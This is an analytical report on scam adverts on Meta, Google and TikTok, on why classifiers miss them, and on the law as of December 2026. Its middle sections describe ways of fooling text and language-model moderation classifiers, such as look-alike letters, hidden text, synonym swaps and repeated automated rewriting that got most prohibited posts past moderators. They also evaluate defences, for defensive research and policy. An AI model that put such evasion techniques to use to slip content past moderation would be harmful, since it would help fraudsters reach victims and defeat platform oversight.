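Between December 2025 and March 2026, BEUC and consumer groups in 13 countries sent Meta, TikTok and Google reports of 893 adverts they considered fraudulent. According to BEUC's *Consumer groups file complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google* (2026), the platforms took down only 27% of the adverts and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports.

BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* lists removal rates of 60% for Google and 21% for TikTok. In another 37% of cases, TikTok replied that the advert had gone before it could review it. Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports it received. The platforms are hard to rank because BEUC gives a removal rate for Google and TikTok but a rejection rate for Meta. TikTok's removal rate is also misleadingly low if many of those adverts really had already gone.

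Google and Meta rejected the complaints, which BEUC made under the European Union's Digital Services Act. In Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*, Google repeats that it blocks over 99% of prohibited adverts before they run, and Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in a year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. These figures could be right even if both companies handle reports badly, because the consumer groups searched for adverts that were already live, which were from the small fraction that the companies had missed or allowed.

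In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters sending them private messages, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff hoped to reduce that share to 75% or less.

An ignored report explains why an advert kept running but doesn't explain why it started. The delay still matters for losses, because the advert can reach more victims every day. According to one of Meta's documents, a second review takes long enough for scammers to "accomplish their objectives".

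### The same missed adverts, with and without manipulation

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 adverts, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Fraudulent adverts caught | Fraudulent adverts that run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording, normal threshold | 95% | 500 |
| Reworded adverts, normal threshold | 80% | 2,000 |
| Plain wording, strict threshold for action | 60% | 4,000 |

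Rewording scam adverts quadruples the number that run. But if the platform acts only when it is nearly certain that an advert is a scam, twice as many get through without any manipulation.

The platform has a reason to use the strict threshold. If the normal threshold flags 1% of the 990,000 honest adverts, it blocks 9,900 of them, more than the 9,500 fraudulent adverts it catches. If the strict threshold flags only 0.1% of honest adverts, it blocks 990 of them and 6,000 fraudulent ones. A much larger share of the blocked adverts is then fraudulent, and the platform keeps the revenue from thousands more adverts, both honest and fraudulent.

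Someone outside the platform who finds 2,000 scam adverts can't tell whether scammers cut the classifier's detection rate from 95% to 80% by rewording their adverts, or whether the classifier never caught more than 80%.

The threshold also changes how much harm rewording does. At the normal threshold, 2,000 adverts run, and 1,500 of them (75%) run because they were reworded. If rewording cuts detection at the strict threshold from 60% to 50%, 5,000 adverts run, but only 1,000 of them (20%) run because they were reworded.

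Some scam adverts run both because they were reworded to fool the classifier and because the platform's threshold is high. For example, a plainly worded advert might score 0.97 on a platform that acts at 0.95. If the fraudster rewords it and the score falls to 0.80, the advert runs. It would have been caught without the rewording, or if the platform had acted at 0.5. Any loss therefore counts towards both causes, so separate estimates of each cause's share can add up to more than 100%.

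### What share of the losses comes from altered wording?

The quantity we would like to know is

share = losses from adverts that ran only because of altered wording / all losses from scam adverts.

No figures are available for the losses from scam promotions or for how much fooled classifiers contribute to them. The FTC's total for fraud losses includes scams that didn't involve adverts, and no platform has published a count of adverts that got past its classifiers because someone changed their wording.

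Some adverts cause far greater losses than others, so counting adverts would not be enough. In the invented example, suppose the 1,500 adverts that ran because of their wording sold fake shoes and each cost victims $10,000, while the other 500 promoted investments and each cost victims $300,000. The reworded adverts would make up 75% of the missed adverts but only $15 million of the $165 million lost, or 9%. Real campaigns are also very uneven. Four that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in $67 million a month in advertising revenue.

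Altered wording may be a minor cause of scam losses at Meta. Reuters found that much of the fraud came from advertisers that the company's warning systems had already flagged. Many of the illegal financial adverts that Britain's FCA found on Meta's platforms also came from advertisers the regulator had already reported.

Meta's experience in China also suggests that enforcement matters a great deal. Scams and other banned content brought in 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue before a special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Reuters links the rebound to an influx of new agencies, but advertisers may also have found new ways to disguise their ads, so changes in enforcement might not explain all of it.

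This evidence is biased, however, because Meta's estimates, like Google's count of blocked adverts, rely largely on what the company's own systems detect. Adverts whose wording hides the signs of fraud could be missing. Altered wording might therefore matter more than the documents suggest, and it may matter more on platforms that act at lower thresholds. The evidence is compatible with fooled classifiers contributing close to none of the losses or a substantial share.

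To estimate the share due to fooled classifiers, a platform would need to randomly sample all the adverts it ran, including those with low scores, and have experts identify the scams. It would then need the score, threshold and any reports for each one, along with the page that users saw. Earlier rejected versions would be especially useful, because if the platform blocked an advert and then accepted a reworded version with the same meaning from the same account, the new wording is probably why it was accepted. For adverts with no earlier version, researchers could rewrite the claim in plain words, check with readers that the meaning was the same, and run both texts through the classifier in use at the time.

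Interviewees in *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, published by the British communications regulator Ofcom, say that platforms with their own advertising systems usually have more data and more direct control than those that rely on outside ones. Meta, Google and TikTok could therefore do most of this work themselves. Fraudsters constantly change tactics, according to the interviewees, so a platform would have to repeat the work regularly.

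The platform would still not know how much money victims lost to each advert. Banks and police have some of that information, but a victim who reports a fraud weeks later may not remember which advert started it. Investigators would need to match the victim's clicks to the platform's advert records and then to the payments. Even then, the result would overstate the losses that better classifiers could prevent, because a fraudster whose advert is blocked can try another account. When Meta's staff proposed closing some of the worst Chinese accounts in 2025, they predicted that the advertisers would move their spending to other accounts.

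## Which changes to the classifier make it harder to fool?

Several changes make a classifier harder to fool, but no test so far has shown that any of them stops an attacker who can rewrite a text freely and keep trying. Cleaning the text removes specific disguises with almost no downside. Training one news classifier on texts deliberately altered to be hard to classify raised its accuracy under attack from 19% to 52%. Mathematical guarantees cover changes to a few words but not paraphrases.

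### Cleaning the text first

Input normalisation converts text to a standard visible form before the classifier reads it. In the simulated trading system that Rizvani and colleagues built, look-alike letters in a company's name caused the program to discard headlines. The team wrote a short cleaning step that changes those letters back. It stopped this attack every time and took less than 0.1 seconds per headline on an ordinary computer.

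The perfect score is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle other attacks, because the cleaning step reverses the same list of substitutions that the team used to create the disguise. A look-alike character not on the list would get past it. The step also does nothing about hidden text, the team's other alteration. Web pages can hide text in many ways, and a filter that catches one can miss another.

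Broader cleaning rules catch more disguises but can damage legitimate text. For example, a rule might replace every vertical bar with a letter it resembles. Rizvani and colleagues found a real headline about J.P. Morgan that this rule would corrupt, because it used the bar as a separator. Converting every Cyrillic letter to its Latin lookalike would garble a genuine Russian name. A rule that changed only words with mixed alphabets would do less damage but catch fewer disguises.

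A firm could instead run character recognition on a screenshot of the page to extract the text a reader would see. Rizvani and colleagues mention this option but cite recent work that found it unreliable too. They recommend that news providers store both the raw text and the displayed version of each headline so that someone can compare them.

None of this helps against synonyms or paraphrases, which use ordinary, visible letters. Resisting those requires changing the classifier itself.

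### Training on the hardest alterations

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label altered texts correctly. In the simplest version, engineers run a known attack, add the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels, and retrain the classifier. This requires knowing the attack in advance and covers only a tiny share of the possible alterations.

A more general version looks for the worst alteration during training. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters, θ, to reduce its average loss, L, which measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training chooses θ to minimise

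average over texts of [ largest value of L(f(x + δ), y) over all allowed changes δ ],

where f is the classifier with parameters θ, x is the text's numerical representation, y is the correct label, and δ is a change no larger than a set limit. Suppose a headline has a loss of 0.2 in its original wording, and 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 after three allowed changes. Ordinary training tries to reduce the 0.2. Adversarial training finds the 1.6 and reduces that, then searches again, because a different change may now be the worst.

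The search alters the numbers that represent the words rather than the words themselves, so it can use the model's gradient to find, in a few steps, a change that makes the model perform worse. The drawback is that the altered numbers may not correspond to any real word.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences for BERT, including a new one of their own. They tested them on AG News and on film reviews. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words in a news item, choosing from at most 50 replacements for each word, and had to keep an automatic similarity score of at least 0.84. These are some of the accuracy figures for news:

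| Classifier | Original texts | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Trained on examples from known attacks | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB (searches for small changes) | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ (searches more widely) | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| RanMASK (hides random words) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

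The team's own method, FreeLB++, did best against two of the three attacks. It removes the fixed limit on δ and searches for longer. In this test, it was also slightly more accurate than ordinary BERT on the original texts. Its main drawback is training time, because each search step needs another pass through the model and the team used 30 steps for news. On film reviews, the method raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 45.3%.

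Some of the remaining errors may not be real failures, because many of TextFooler's replacements change the meaning of the text, and a minimum similarity score of 0.84 is too low to prevent that. All the classifiers in this comparison probably resist adversarial examples that preserve meaning better than the table suggests. The results are from 2021 and concern BERT, so they are more relevant to small classifiers than to the large models of 2026.

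Some defences work much better when they use the same synonym list as the attacker. SAFER, which trains on random synonym replacements, was 46.6% accurate under the TextFooler attack when it used the attacker's list, but 31.8% accurate with a different one. Two similar defences lost 11 and 16 points from the same change. A platform can't control which synonyms an attacker uses, so the lower figures are more realistic.

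### Why voting looks better than it is

SAFER makes many copies of each text, each with different random synonyms, and combines the classifier's results for them. Under the TextFooler attack, its accuracy was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it chose the category predicted for the most copies.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this jump to a weakness of the attack. TextFooler uses the score to choose its edits. An average score might fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.6, so the attacker can see that the edits are helping. But the copies tend to vote almost unanimously, so the vote count might stay at 100 to 0 after both edits, and the attacker can't tell whether they helped.

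An attacker could get around voting by practising on a substitute model that gives scores. Voting would also add less protection on a platform that tells advertisers only whether it accepted their advert, because it already hides its scores.

### Guarantees for small changes

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated limit can change the classifier's output. One way to get it is to classify many randomly altered copies of a text, take the majority vote, and calculate how many votes an attacker could change.

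Suppose a program makes a very large number of copies of an advert, hides each word in each copy with a probability of 90%, and has the classifier vote on each copy. If an attacker replaces one word, only the votes on the 10% of copies that show it can change. With three replaced words, at least one is visible in 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of the copies. If the original vote was 80% "scam" and 20% "acceptable", the worst possible result is 52.9% to 47.1%, and the label is still "scam". Four replacements could affect 34.4% of the votes, enough to reverse the result. This advert is therefore guaranteed to keep its label after any three replacements, however the attacker chooses them.

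This protection reduces accuracy on unaltered text because the classifier has only a tenth of the words to work from. RanMASK, which hides words in this way, was 2.8 percentage points less accurate than ordinary BERT on unaltered news.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended such guarantees from synonym replacement to inserting, deleting and reordering words. For insertions, their method adds random noise to the words' numerical representations. The label can't change if the attacker moves those representations by less than

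R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two categories, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 1, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a limit of 1.28, while a vote of 60% to 40% gives only 0.25. More noise can also increase the limit, but too much makes the text impossible to classify.

Across 24 combinations of dataset, model and type of edit, the method correctly classified and certified 90.2% of texts on average, compared with 91.2% accuracy for ordinary models. This small gap understates the accuracy lost by requiring a guarantee, because the 90.2% includes texts whose guarantees are very small. It also uses the best noise level for each combination, which was usually the lowest. Requiring a larger guarantee reduces the share of texts that qualify, and beyond a certain size none do.

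Zhang and colleagues give the example of a limit of 2, at which BERT could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from each word's five nearest neighbours in the model's representation, but only about 11% of those drawn from the nearest 50.

A guarantee against word changes rarely covers paraphrasing, because a paraphrase can change most of the words in a sentence at once. Zhang and colleagues treat paraphrasing as a separate kind of attack and focus on word changes.

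Raising the limit would make the model ignore some changes that matter. "Profit rose" and "profit fell" differ by one word, so a guarantee that covers any single-word replacement forces a financial sentiment model to give both the same label. Restricting the guarantee to synonyms helps only if the synonym list is good, and automatically generated lists sometimes include opposites. Such guarantees therefore suit topic classifiers better, since a story about profits is a business story whether they rose or fell.

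### A theory of financial paraphrases

Newer theory tries to deal with paraphrase directly. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use one model to measure how far a paraphrase has moved from the original meaning and compare this with its effect on the classifier under attack. A sentence is vulnerable if a small movement in meaning can cause a large movement in the classifier's score. Their index of resistance is

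Z = margin / sensitivity,

where the margin is the distance between the sentence's score and the point at which the label changes, and the sensitivity is the fastest rate at which rewording can move the score for each unit of change in meaning. If the margin is 0.6 and the sensitivity is 2, Z is 0.3. The theory then predicts that some paraphrase a little more than 0.3 units away could change the label. On their scale, 0.3 units corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.955, which most attacks would accept as the same meaning.

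A test of the index Z on FinBERT used 185 sentences from Financial PhraseBank and up to 40 paraphrases of each, made with the method of Leippold and Turetken. In pairs where only one sentence had a close paraphrase that changed FinBERT's label, Z ranked that sentence as more vulnerable 91% of the time. Z could help a firm decide which sentences to check again.

However, the test is partly circular, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculated Z from FinBERT's responses to the same paraphrases whose effects they then used Z to predict. They also don't compare Z with the simpler approach of rechecking sentences that have a small margin.

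The theory is much weaker as a guarantee. It gives an upper limit on the share of sentences that a paraphrase of a given distance could flip, but this limit reaches 100% at quite small distances. Over most of the range, the limits are, in the paper's words, "close to vacuous".

Its most practical result is that testing a classifier with only a few paraphrases can understate how easily it is fooled. The search found label-changing paraphrases for about 11% of sentences when it used four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence, 31% when it used 25, and 39% when it used all of them. The theoretical estimate was about 97%, which is too high because it assumes that scores keep moving at their initial rate. The true share is unknown, but failing to find a misleading paraphrase is weak evidence that none exists. Anyone who claims that a classifier resists paraphrase should therefore report how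 many paraphrases they tried.

### Defences built on language models

Platforms that use language models can also change how they present the task. The clearest improvement in EVADE-Bench, the test of disguised product claims, came from merging overlapping rules. Clearer rules help a model identify which rule a detected claim breaks, but do little to help it detect claims it would otherwise miss.

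Xu and colleagues also split image review between two AI agents, one that describes the image and one that applies the rules to the description. They report notable accuracy gains, which is plausible because most of the image errors they examined came from failing to find or understand the rules. But if the first agent leaves a disguised claim out of its description, the second cannot recover it. EVADE-Bench is also a fixed collection, so neither result shows what would happen when a seller revises a rejected listing.

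Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a classifier harder to fool. In the trading experiments, OpenAI's O3 was still 88.4% accurate when company names were disguised. On EVADE-Bench's texts, letting Qwen3-32B reason at length lowered its full accuracy from 26.2% to 24.7%. Reasoning may help more with disguised names because each has a single correct reading to recover, while an ambiguous rule has no single correct reading. In EvoHarmBench, the test in which a program kept rewriting prohibited posts, the moderators had to give a brief reason before each verdict, and most of the rewrites still got past them.

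Another approach is to look up a claim instead of judging its wording. *Toward a Safer Web* (Aldahoul and Zaki, 2025) presents a system of several AI agents that compares web text with a database of 5,000 headlines that fact-checkers had rated false or unproven. The system converts the text into a numerical representation, retrieves the most similar headline, and uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check whether the two make the same claim.

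In the test, GPT-4o mini turned false headlines into multiple-choice questions, long articles and short passages in five other languages. The system caught 95.2% to 99.3% of the false items, depending on the format, and correctly passed 87.3% to 95.2% of the true ones. Wording matters less to this system because it compares whole claims.

These results apply only to falsehoods that someone has already recorded, because the database contained the headlines used in the test. A new false claim would match nothing in the database. Fraudsters often reuse a successful story, so a platform could still use the method against investment scams by storing known scam promotions and looking for rewritten versions.

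The comparison with Llama alone is less impressive than it looks, because Llama wasn't asked to check the items. Without the database, it flagged between 0% and 2.3% of the altered false items when told to translate, summarise or answer them. When the researchers asked it directly whether the original headlines contained misinformation, it identified 53% of the false ones.

A system with several agents may still have only one that decides the verdict. The "judge" agent checks that every piece of text was processed and that the system's notice to the user matches the detector's verdict, but not whether the verdict is right. Another agent guesses the topic, which typically makes the search two to four times faster. But its guesses included the right topic for only 78% to 91% of items, and a wrong guess can exclude the matching headline.

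False positives could be a serious problem. If 100 of 10,000 items are false and all have the multiple-choice format, the system would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 1,000 true ones. Ordinary web text may resemble the stored headlines less than the true headlines in the test did, so the system could flag fewer true items in practice. An article that debunks a false claim might also match that claim.

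### Does training on past moderation decisions help?

Jian and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, then ran EvoHarmBench's twelve rounds of rewriting against each. The attack success rate is again the share of rewrites that passed moderation and kept their message, according to the program's own rating.

| Model | Before training | After training |
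|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

The only improvement was small and came mainly from pornographic posts. For gambling and fraud, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against all three models, before and after training.

This is good evidence that ordinary moderation data is not enough, but it is not evidence against adversarial training, because none of the 5,000 posts were rewrites from the attack. A fairer test of adversarial training would retrain each model on the successful rewrites and then let the attacker start again. A model could also become harder to fool while the attacker's success rate stays near 100%, because that rate doesn't show whether the attacker needed more rounds.

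### Why the attacker must be allowed to adapt

A defence changes which alterations fool the classifier, so testing it on old adversarial examples shows only whether it stops those examples. Adaptive evaluation lets the attacker revise the text after seeing the defence's response, as a real advertiser can after a rejection. In EvoHarmBench, repeated rewriting roughly doubled the leading models' miss rate, so the test without rewriting had greatly underestimated how often they could be fooled.

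Repeated attempts help an attacker even if they learn nothing from each rejection. If a defence blocks 90% of rewrites and each attempt is independent, twelve attempts give the attacker a 72% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹²). Learning from rejections raises that chance, while using rewrites that all share the feature the classifier detects lowers it.

Few defences have been tested against attacks designed to beat them. Li and colleagues ran their attacks against each defended classifier and let them use its scores, but the attacks weren't designed to deal with voting. Aldahoul and Zaki rewrote each headline once in each format, without feedback from the classifier. Zhang and colleagues reused texts that had fooled undefended models. Their method correctly classified and certified 88.0% of TextFooler's examples, but an attacker who knew about the defence would look for different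 examples. The guarantees hold against every attacker who stays within the limit, including one who knows about the defence.

To test a defence convincingly, researchers would tell the attacker how it works, fix the number of attempts, and have people check that the texts that fool the classifier keep their meaning. They would also run the same defence on honest texts, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass a test containing only harmful ones.

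### What each defence costs

| Defence | Extra work for each text | Effect on honest text |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting look-alike letters | Less than 0.1 seconds | Broad rules damage some names and symbols |
| FreeLB++ | None after training | Accuracy on news up by 0.6 points |
| RanMASK | 100 classifications | Accuracy on news down by 2.8 points |
| Text-CRS | About 100,000 classifications | Accuracy down by about 1 point on average |
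| Matching against known false claims | A database search and a call to a language model | 5% to 13% of true items flagged |

Narrow cleaning rules and adversarial training add almost no delay, so a trading firm or platform has little reason not to use them. Certification is much slower. If each classification takes a thousandth of a second, certifying one text with 100,000 classifications takes 100 seconds. At that rate, certifying the 8.3 billion adverts that Google blocked or removed in 2025 would take about 26,000 years of computing time. A firm could still use certification to audit a sample of texts or to compare two classifiers before choosing one.

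Rizvani and colleagues recommend combining text cleaning with a model that can raise an alarm or stop a trade when a headline looks manipulated. Platforms might similarly run quick checks on everything and save slow ones for doubtful cases, but a successfully disguised text wouldn't look doubtful and so would skip the slow checks. To catch such texts, a platform could rewrite a sample of accepted adverts in plain words and recheck any that then score much higher. This would require at least one language-model call per sampled advert, and it would work only if the rewrite recovered the disguised meaning.

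## What can platforms and regulators do besides improving the classifier?

Verifying an advertiser's identity and its legal right to sell what it offers seems to cut financial scam adverts sharply where platforms enforce the check. According to Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), the FCA reports that financial scam adverts on Google in the UK initially fell by nearly 100% in 2021, after Google began to accept only financial adverts that an authorised firm had placed or approved. Most of the evidence is before-and-after figures from official bodies that favour the policy. Classifier mistakes can also still let scam adverts avoid the checks, because a platform first has to recognise that an advert is financial.

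### Checking who is speaking

For a British investment advert, advertiser verification has to establish that the FCA's public register lists the firm and that the advertiser is that firm. Fraudsters often quote a genuine firm's registration number but link to a copy of its website, so a platform that only looked up the number would approve them. In Ofcom's example, the platform compares the advertiser's details with the register, then emails a one-time code to an address at the web domain that matches the firm's entry. A fraudster who doesn't control the real firm's email never receives the code. The platform also searches the FCA's Warning List, which named about 18,000 firms in April 2026.

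None of these steps depends on the advert's wording, which is an advantage when honest and fraudulent funds describe themselves in the same terms. But the platform still needs to know which adverts to check. Asking advertisers to declare that they sell financial products identifies only the honest ones, so Ofcom expects platforms to screen every advert with software.

The classifier's task is easier here than in ordinary moderation because it only has to detect whether an advert is about investments, not whether it is fraudulent. A false positive also does less harm, because a lawful firm proves its status once and then continues to advertise. The platform can therefore set a low decision threshold, which makes disguised wording less likely to evade detection. An advert that only invites people to join a club or a free course might still get through.

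If platforms verified every advertiser's identity, they would not need to recognise which adverts are financial. Someone with a genuine passport could still run a fraud, but the platform could more easily keep that person out after a ban.

### Does verification reduce scam adverts?

The figure for Google comes without a baseline or a definition of a scam advert, and the word "initial" leaves open whether fraudsters later found a way back. Some may also have moved to other platforms.

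Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that requires platforms to verify the identities and licences of financial advertisers. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam adverts then fell by 96%. Ofcom warns that this figure lacks definitions and a baseline, and might partly reflect changes in how people detected or reported the adverts.

A Reuters reporter submitted the same invented advert for a high-return investment to Facebook in the UK and Australia without declaring it as financial. Facebook ran the advert in the UK. In Australia, where the law requires platforms to check financial advertisers' licences, it blocked the advert and asked for proof of authorisation. The test used only one advert, but since the wording was identical, the difference probably came from how Meta applied its rules in each country, not from what its software could recognise.

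Voluntary policies have worked less well. Google, Microsoft's Bing, Meta, X and TikTok changed their rules to accept UK financial adverts only from authorised advertisers, yet the FCA found more than 1,000 unauthorised adverts on Meta's platforms in a single week of November 2025.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), internal documents obtained by Reuters show that Meta expected verifying all advertisers would probably reduce scam adverts significantly, but it introduced the checks only where the law required them, such as in Taiwan and Singapore. Meta's expectation is useful evidence because the company had a financial reason to conclude the opposite.

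### How fraudsters respond

When platforms verify advertisers, accounts that have already passed the checks become more valuable to steal or rent. Ofcom acknowledges that its proposals could lead fraudsters to take over honest advertisers' accounts. It proposes stronger login security and an easy way for owners to report a hijacking. It also wants platforms to repeat their checks when an account changes its name, becomes active again after a long gap or starts to advertise financial services.

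Rented agency accounts are harder to deal with. Under Ofcom's proposal, an advertising agency would have to prove that it acts for at least one of the businesses it advertises. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but an agency with one honest client could still sell access to a fraudster. The separate check on financial advertisers would catch an investment scam if the platform recognised the advert as financial, but an advert for a fake health cure might get through.

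Fraudsters also claim exemptions. The FCA told Ofcom that a fraudster may say an authorised firm has approved the advert, or that the advert is only for wealthy investors, to whom different rules apply. A platform can ask the firm to confirm its approval in writing, and can refuse an exemption that the advertiser can't document.

### Limits on risky accounts

Ofcom proposes that platforms restrict accounts that show signs of risk, for example by limiting their spending, their audience or their use of video, or by reviewing their adverts before publication. Such limits can hurt a fraudster even if the classifier misses every advert. A simple model is

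profit = (money taken per £1 of advertising − 1) × advertising spending − cost of the account.

Spending limits probably work best against scams that take little from victims per pound of advertising, while investment adverts probably also need review before they run. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fraudster pays £300 to rent an account and takes £4 from victims for every £1 of advertising. An account that spends £2,000 before the platform closes it makes a profit of £5,700. If the platform caps spending at £80, the fraudster loses £60. But an investment scam might take £20 for every £1, and would then still make £1,220 under the cap.

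Having staff review the advertisers in a high-risk category is more practical than relying on human review alone to find financial adverts, which Ofcom rules out. The six companies that gave Ofcom figures for 2024/25 opened an average of about 400,000 new advertising accounts each, of which about 1,000 belonged to financial advertisers, or roughly four per working day. Undeclared financial advertisers would add to this number, perhaps greatly, but a small team could still examine each firm's licence and website.

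Platforms already act against accounts on a large scale. Google said it used signals such as illegitimate payment details to suspend over 39.2 million accounts in 2024, most of them before they had shown an advert. Like its count of blocked adverts, this figure doesn't show how many fraudulent accounts Google missed.

### After an advert goes live

The page an advert links to can look harmless during review and turn into a scam afterwards, or show reviewers something different from what users see. Platforms can revisit the page while the advert is running, preferably from an internet address that the fraudster can't identify as the platform's.

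Outsiders can help if they can see the adverts. Ofcom proposes a public library that keeps every advert while it is live and for a year afterwards, along with any previous names of the account that placed it. Searching by account would find adverts whose disguised wording a keyword search would miss. The old names could also reveal that an account now promoting investments used to sell garden furniture.

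Ofcom also wants platforms to treat every complaint about a possibly fraudulent advert as a reason to suspect it, unless the complaint is clearly unfounded, and to give expert organisations their own reporting channel. Better reporting tools achieve little if platforms don't act on the reports, and the platforms took down only 27% of the adverts that BEUC and its partners reported.

Banks have information that platforms lack. If several customers pay the same suspicious account after visiting one website, their bank can send the site's address to platforms, which can then find every advert that leads there, even if the wording has changed. However, the bank usually learns about the scam only after someone has paid, and fraudsters can move to a new address. A mistaken warning could also get an honest firm blocked on several platforms at once.

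### Safeguards for trading on news

According to Rizvani and colleagues, trading systems that process news implicitly treat the text they receive as trustworthy. A firm can instead record who published each headline, which provider delivered it, when the system retrieved it, and which orders followed. The retrieval time matters because publishers correct headlines, so the version online a day later may not be the one the system received.

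The record should include both the raw text and the text as displayed on the page. If an intruder alters a headline on its way to the firm, comparing it with the publisher's page or a second news feed should expose the change. If the company or publisher itself issued the altered version, every copy will match, and only comparing the raw and displayed text could reveal the alteration. The firm could also use the records to rerun past trades with cleaned text and estimate what an alteration cost.

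A limit on order size reduces the damage from false headlines that the classifier misses. Suppose a $1 million fund would normally put 10% of its money into a share after a good headline, but allows only 2% until an independent source confirms the news. If the headline is false and the price falls by 5%, the fund loses $1,000 instead of $5,000. If the headline is true and the price rises by 5% before confirmation arrives, the fund gives up $4,000 of profit. Like insurance, the limit will usually cost money if most headlines are accurate.

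A short delay before trading on news might cost slower funds less than faster ones. Prices recovered within minutes after the false Associated Press report in 2013, so a fund that waited for confirmation would have avoided selling near the bottom. The confirmation has to come from an independent source, since many websites republish the same agency story.

Order limits don't help when a disguised company name makes the system discard a headline, because the system then places no order. Comparing how many stories two feeds match to each company could reveal the missing headlines. There appears to be no published test of how well these trading safeguards work against altered headlines.

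### The law in December 2026

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Digital Services Act: large platforms must assess and reduce risks | In force; the finding against Meta is preliminary |
| EU | Platform liability for some payment fraud | Provisional agreement; does not yet apply |
| UK | Ban on unauthorised financial promotions | In force |
| UK | Platform duties on scam adverts | Passed in 2023, but not yet in force |
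| UK | Ofcom's detailed measures | Proposed |
| US | SAFE Platforms Act | Model bill for states |

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission says Meta didn't properly assess known tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. It also says Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in large numbers, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them.

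The Commission has suggested, but not ordered, measures such as advertiser verification, better training for human reviewers and the exchange of warning signals with banks. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

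A separate EU measure would make platforms pay for some fraud losses. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a payment services regulation. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate banks that had reimbursed the victims. The agreement still needed formal adoption and a transition period, so this liability could not apply before 2027.

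In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 sets out the platforms' own duties, but its rules on scam adverts were not yet in force in July 2026 (Lipson, 2026, *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines*). Companies that break the rules will face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom published its proposals on 10 July 2026 and plans to announce its decisions by mid-2027. The proposals cover paid adverts on the largest platforms, not ordinary users' posts. The government backed them on 1 December, according to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*, but the government's support gives them no legal force.

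American campaigners want similar checks. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) describes a nonprofit's support for the SAFE Platforms Act, a bill that states can adopt. The campaign's key demand is that platforms verify advertisers before running their adverts. The announcement does not mention any state that has passed the bill.

### Cost, privacy and honest advertisers

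Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of its revenue. Communicate Online's *Meta Devised 'Playbook' to Delay Action Against Scam Ads, Reuters Report Reveals* gives Meta's annual revenue as $164.5 billion, so the lost income would be up to $7.9 billion a year. Meta estimated that it earned close to that amount, $7 billion a year, from "higher risk" scam adverts, so much of the loss might be money from scammers. Some of it would come from honest businesses that failed or abandoned the checks.

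Ofcom's estimates for a single platform are far lower, at £109,000 to £313,000 to set up general account checks and £77,200 to £154,000 for financial verification. These exclude the checks for risky accounts and the software needed to find financial adverts, and Ofcom says its estimate for the general checks is probably too low. Large-scale verification is at least feasible, since Communicate Online reports that Google has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

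Small businesses have a stronger objection, which is that a check designed for corporations would reject an honest sole trader who has no company email address and appears on no company register. Ofcom addresses this by letting platforms accept other evidence, such as an identity document or control of a website, and by requiring an appeals process. These measures help, and Ofcom asks platforms to decide appeals "promptly", but a seasonal business can still lose its best weeks while it waits.

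Identity checks also create large stores of personal data. Ofcom doesn't require passports or driving licences, and says that looking up a firm on the FCA's register has little effect on privacy because the information is mostly public. The checks intrude more on individual advertisers, who may have to prove their identity to several platforms.

Some lawful adverts will disappear as well. A platform may find it simpler to accept adverts only from FCA-authorised firms than to check each claimed exemption, and Ofcom's proposals allow this.

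### Would liability lead to stricter thresholds?

If a platform cared only about money, it would block an advert when the expected cost of running it exceeded the income:

p × L > R, or p > R / L,

where p is the probability that the advert is a scam, L is what the platform expects to pay if it is, and R is the income from running it. Suppose R is $950. If each scam costs the platform $1,000, it blocks adverts only above a probability of 95%, the same level as the threshold for banning advertisers that Horwitz and Tham reported at Meta. If each scam costs it $4,750, the threshold falls to 20%. The platform would then stop many more scams, but also many honest adverts that look suspicious.

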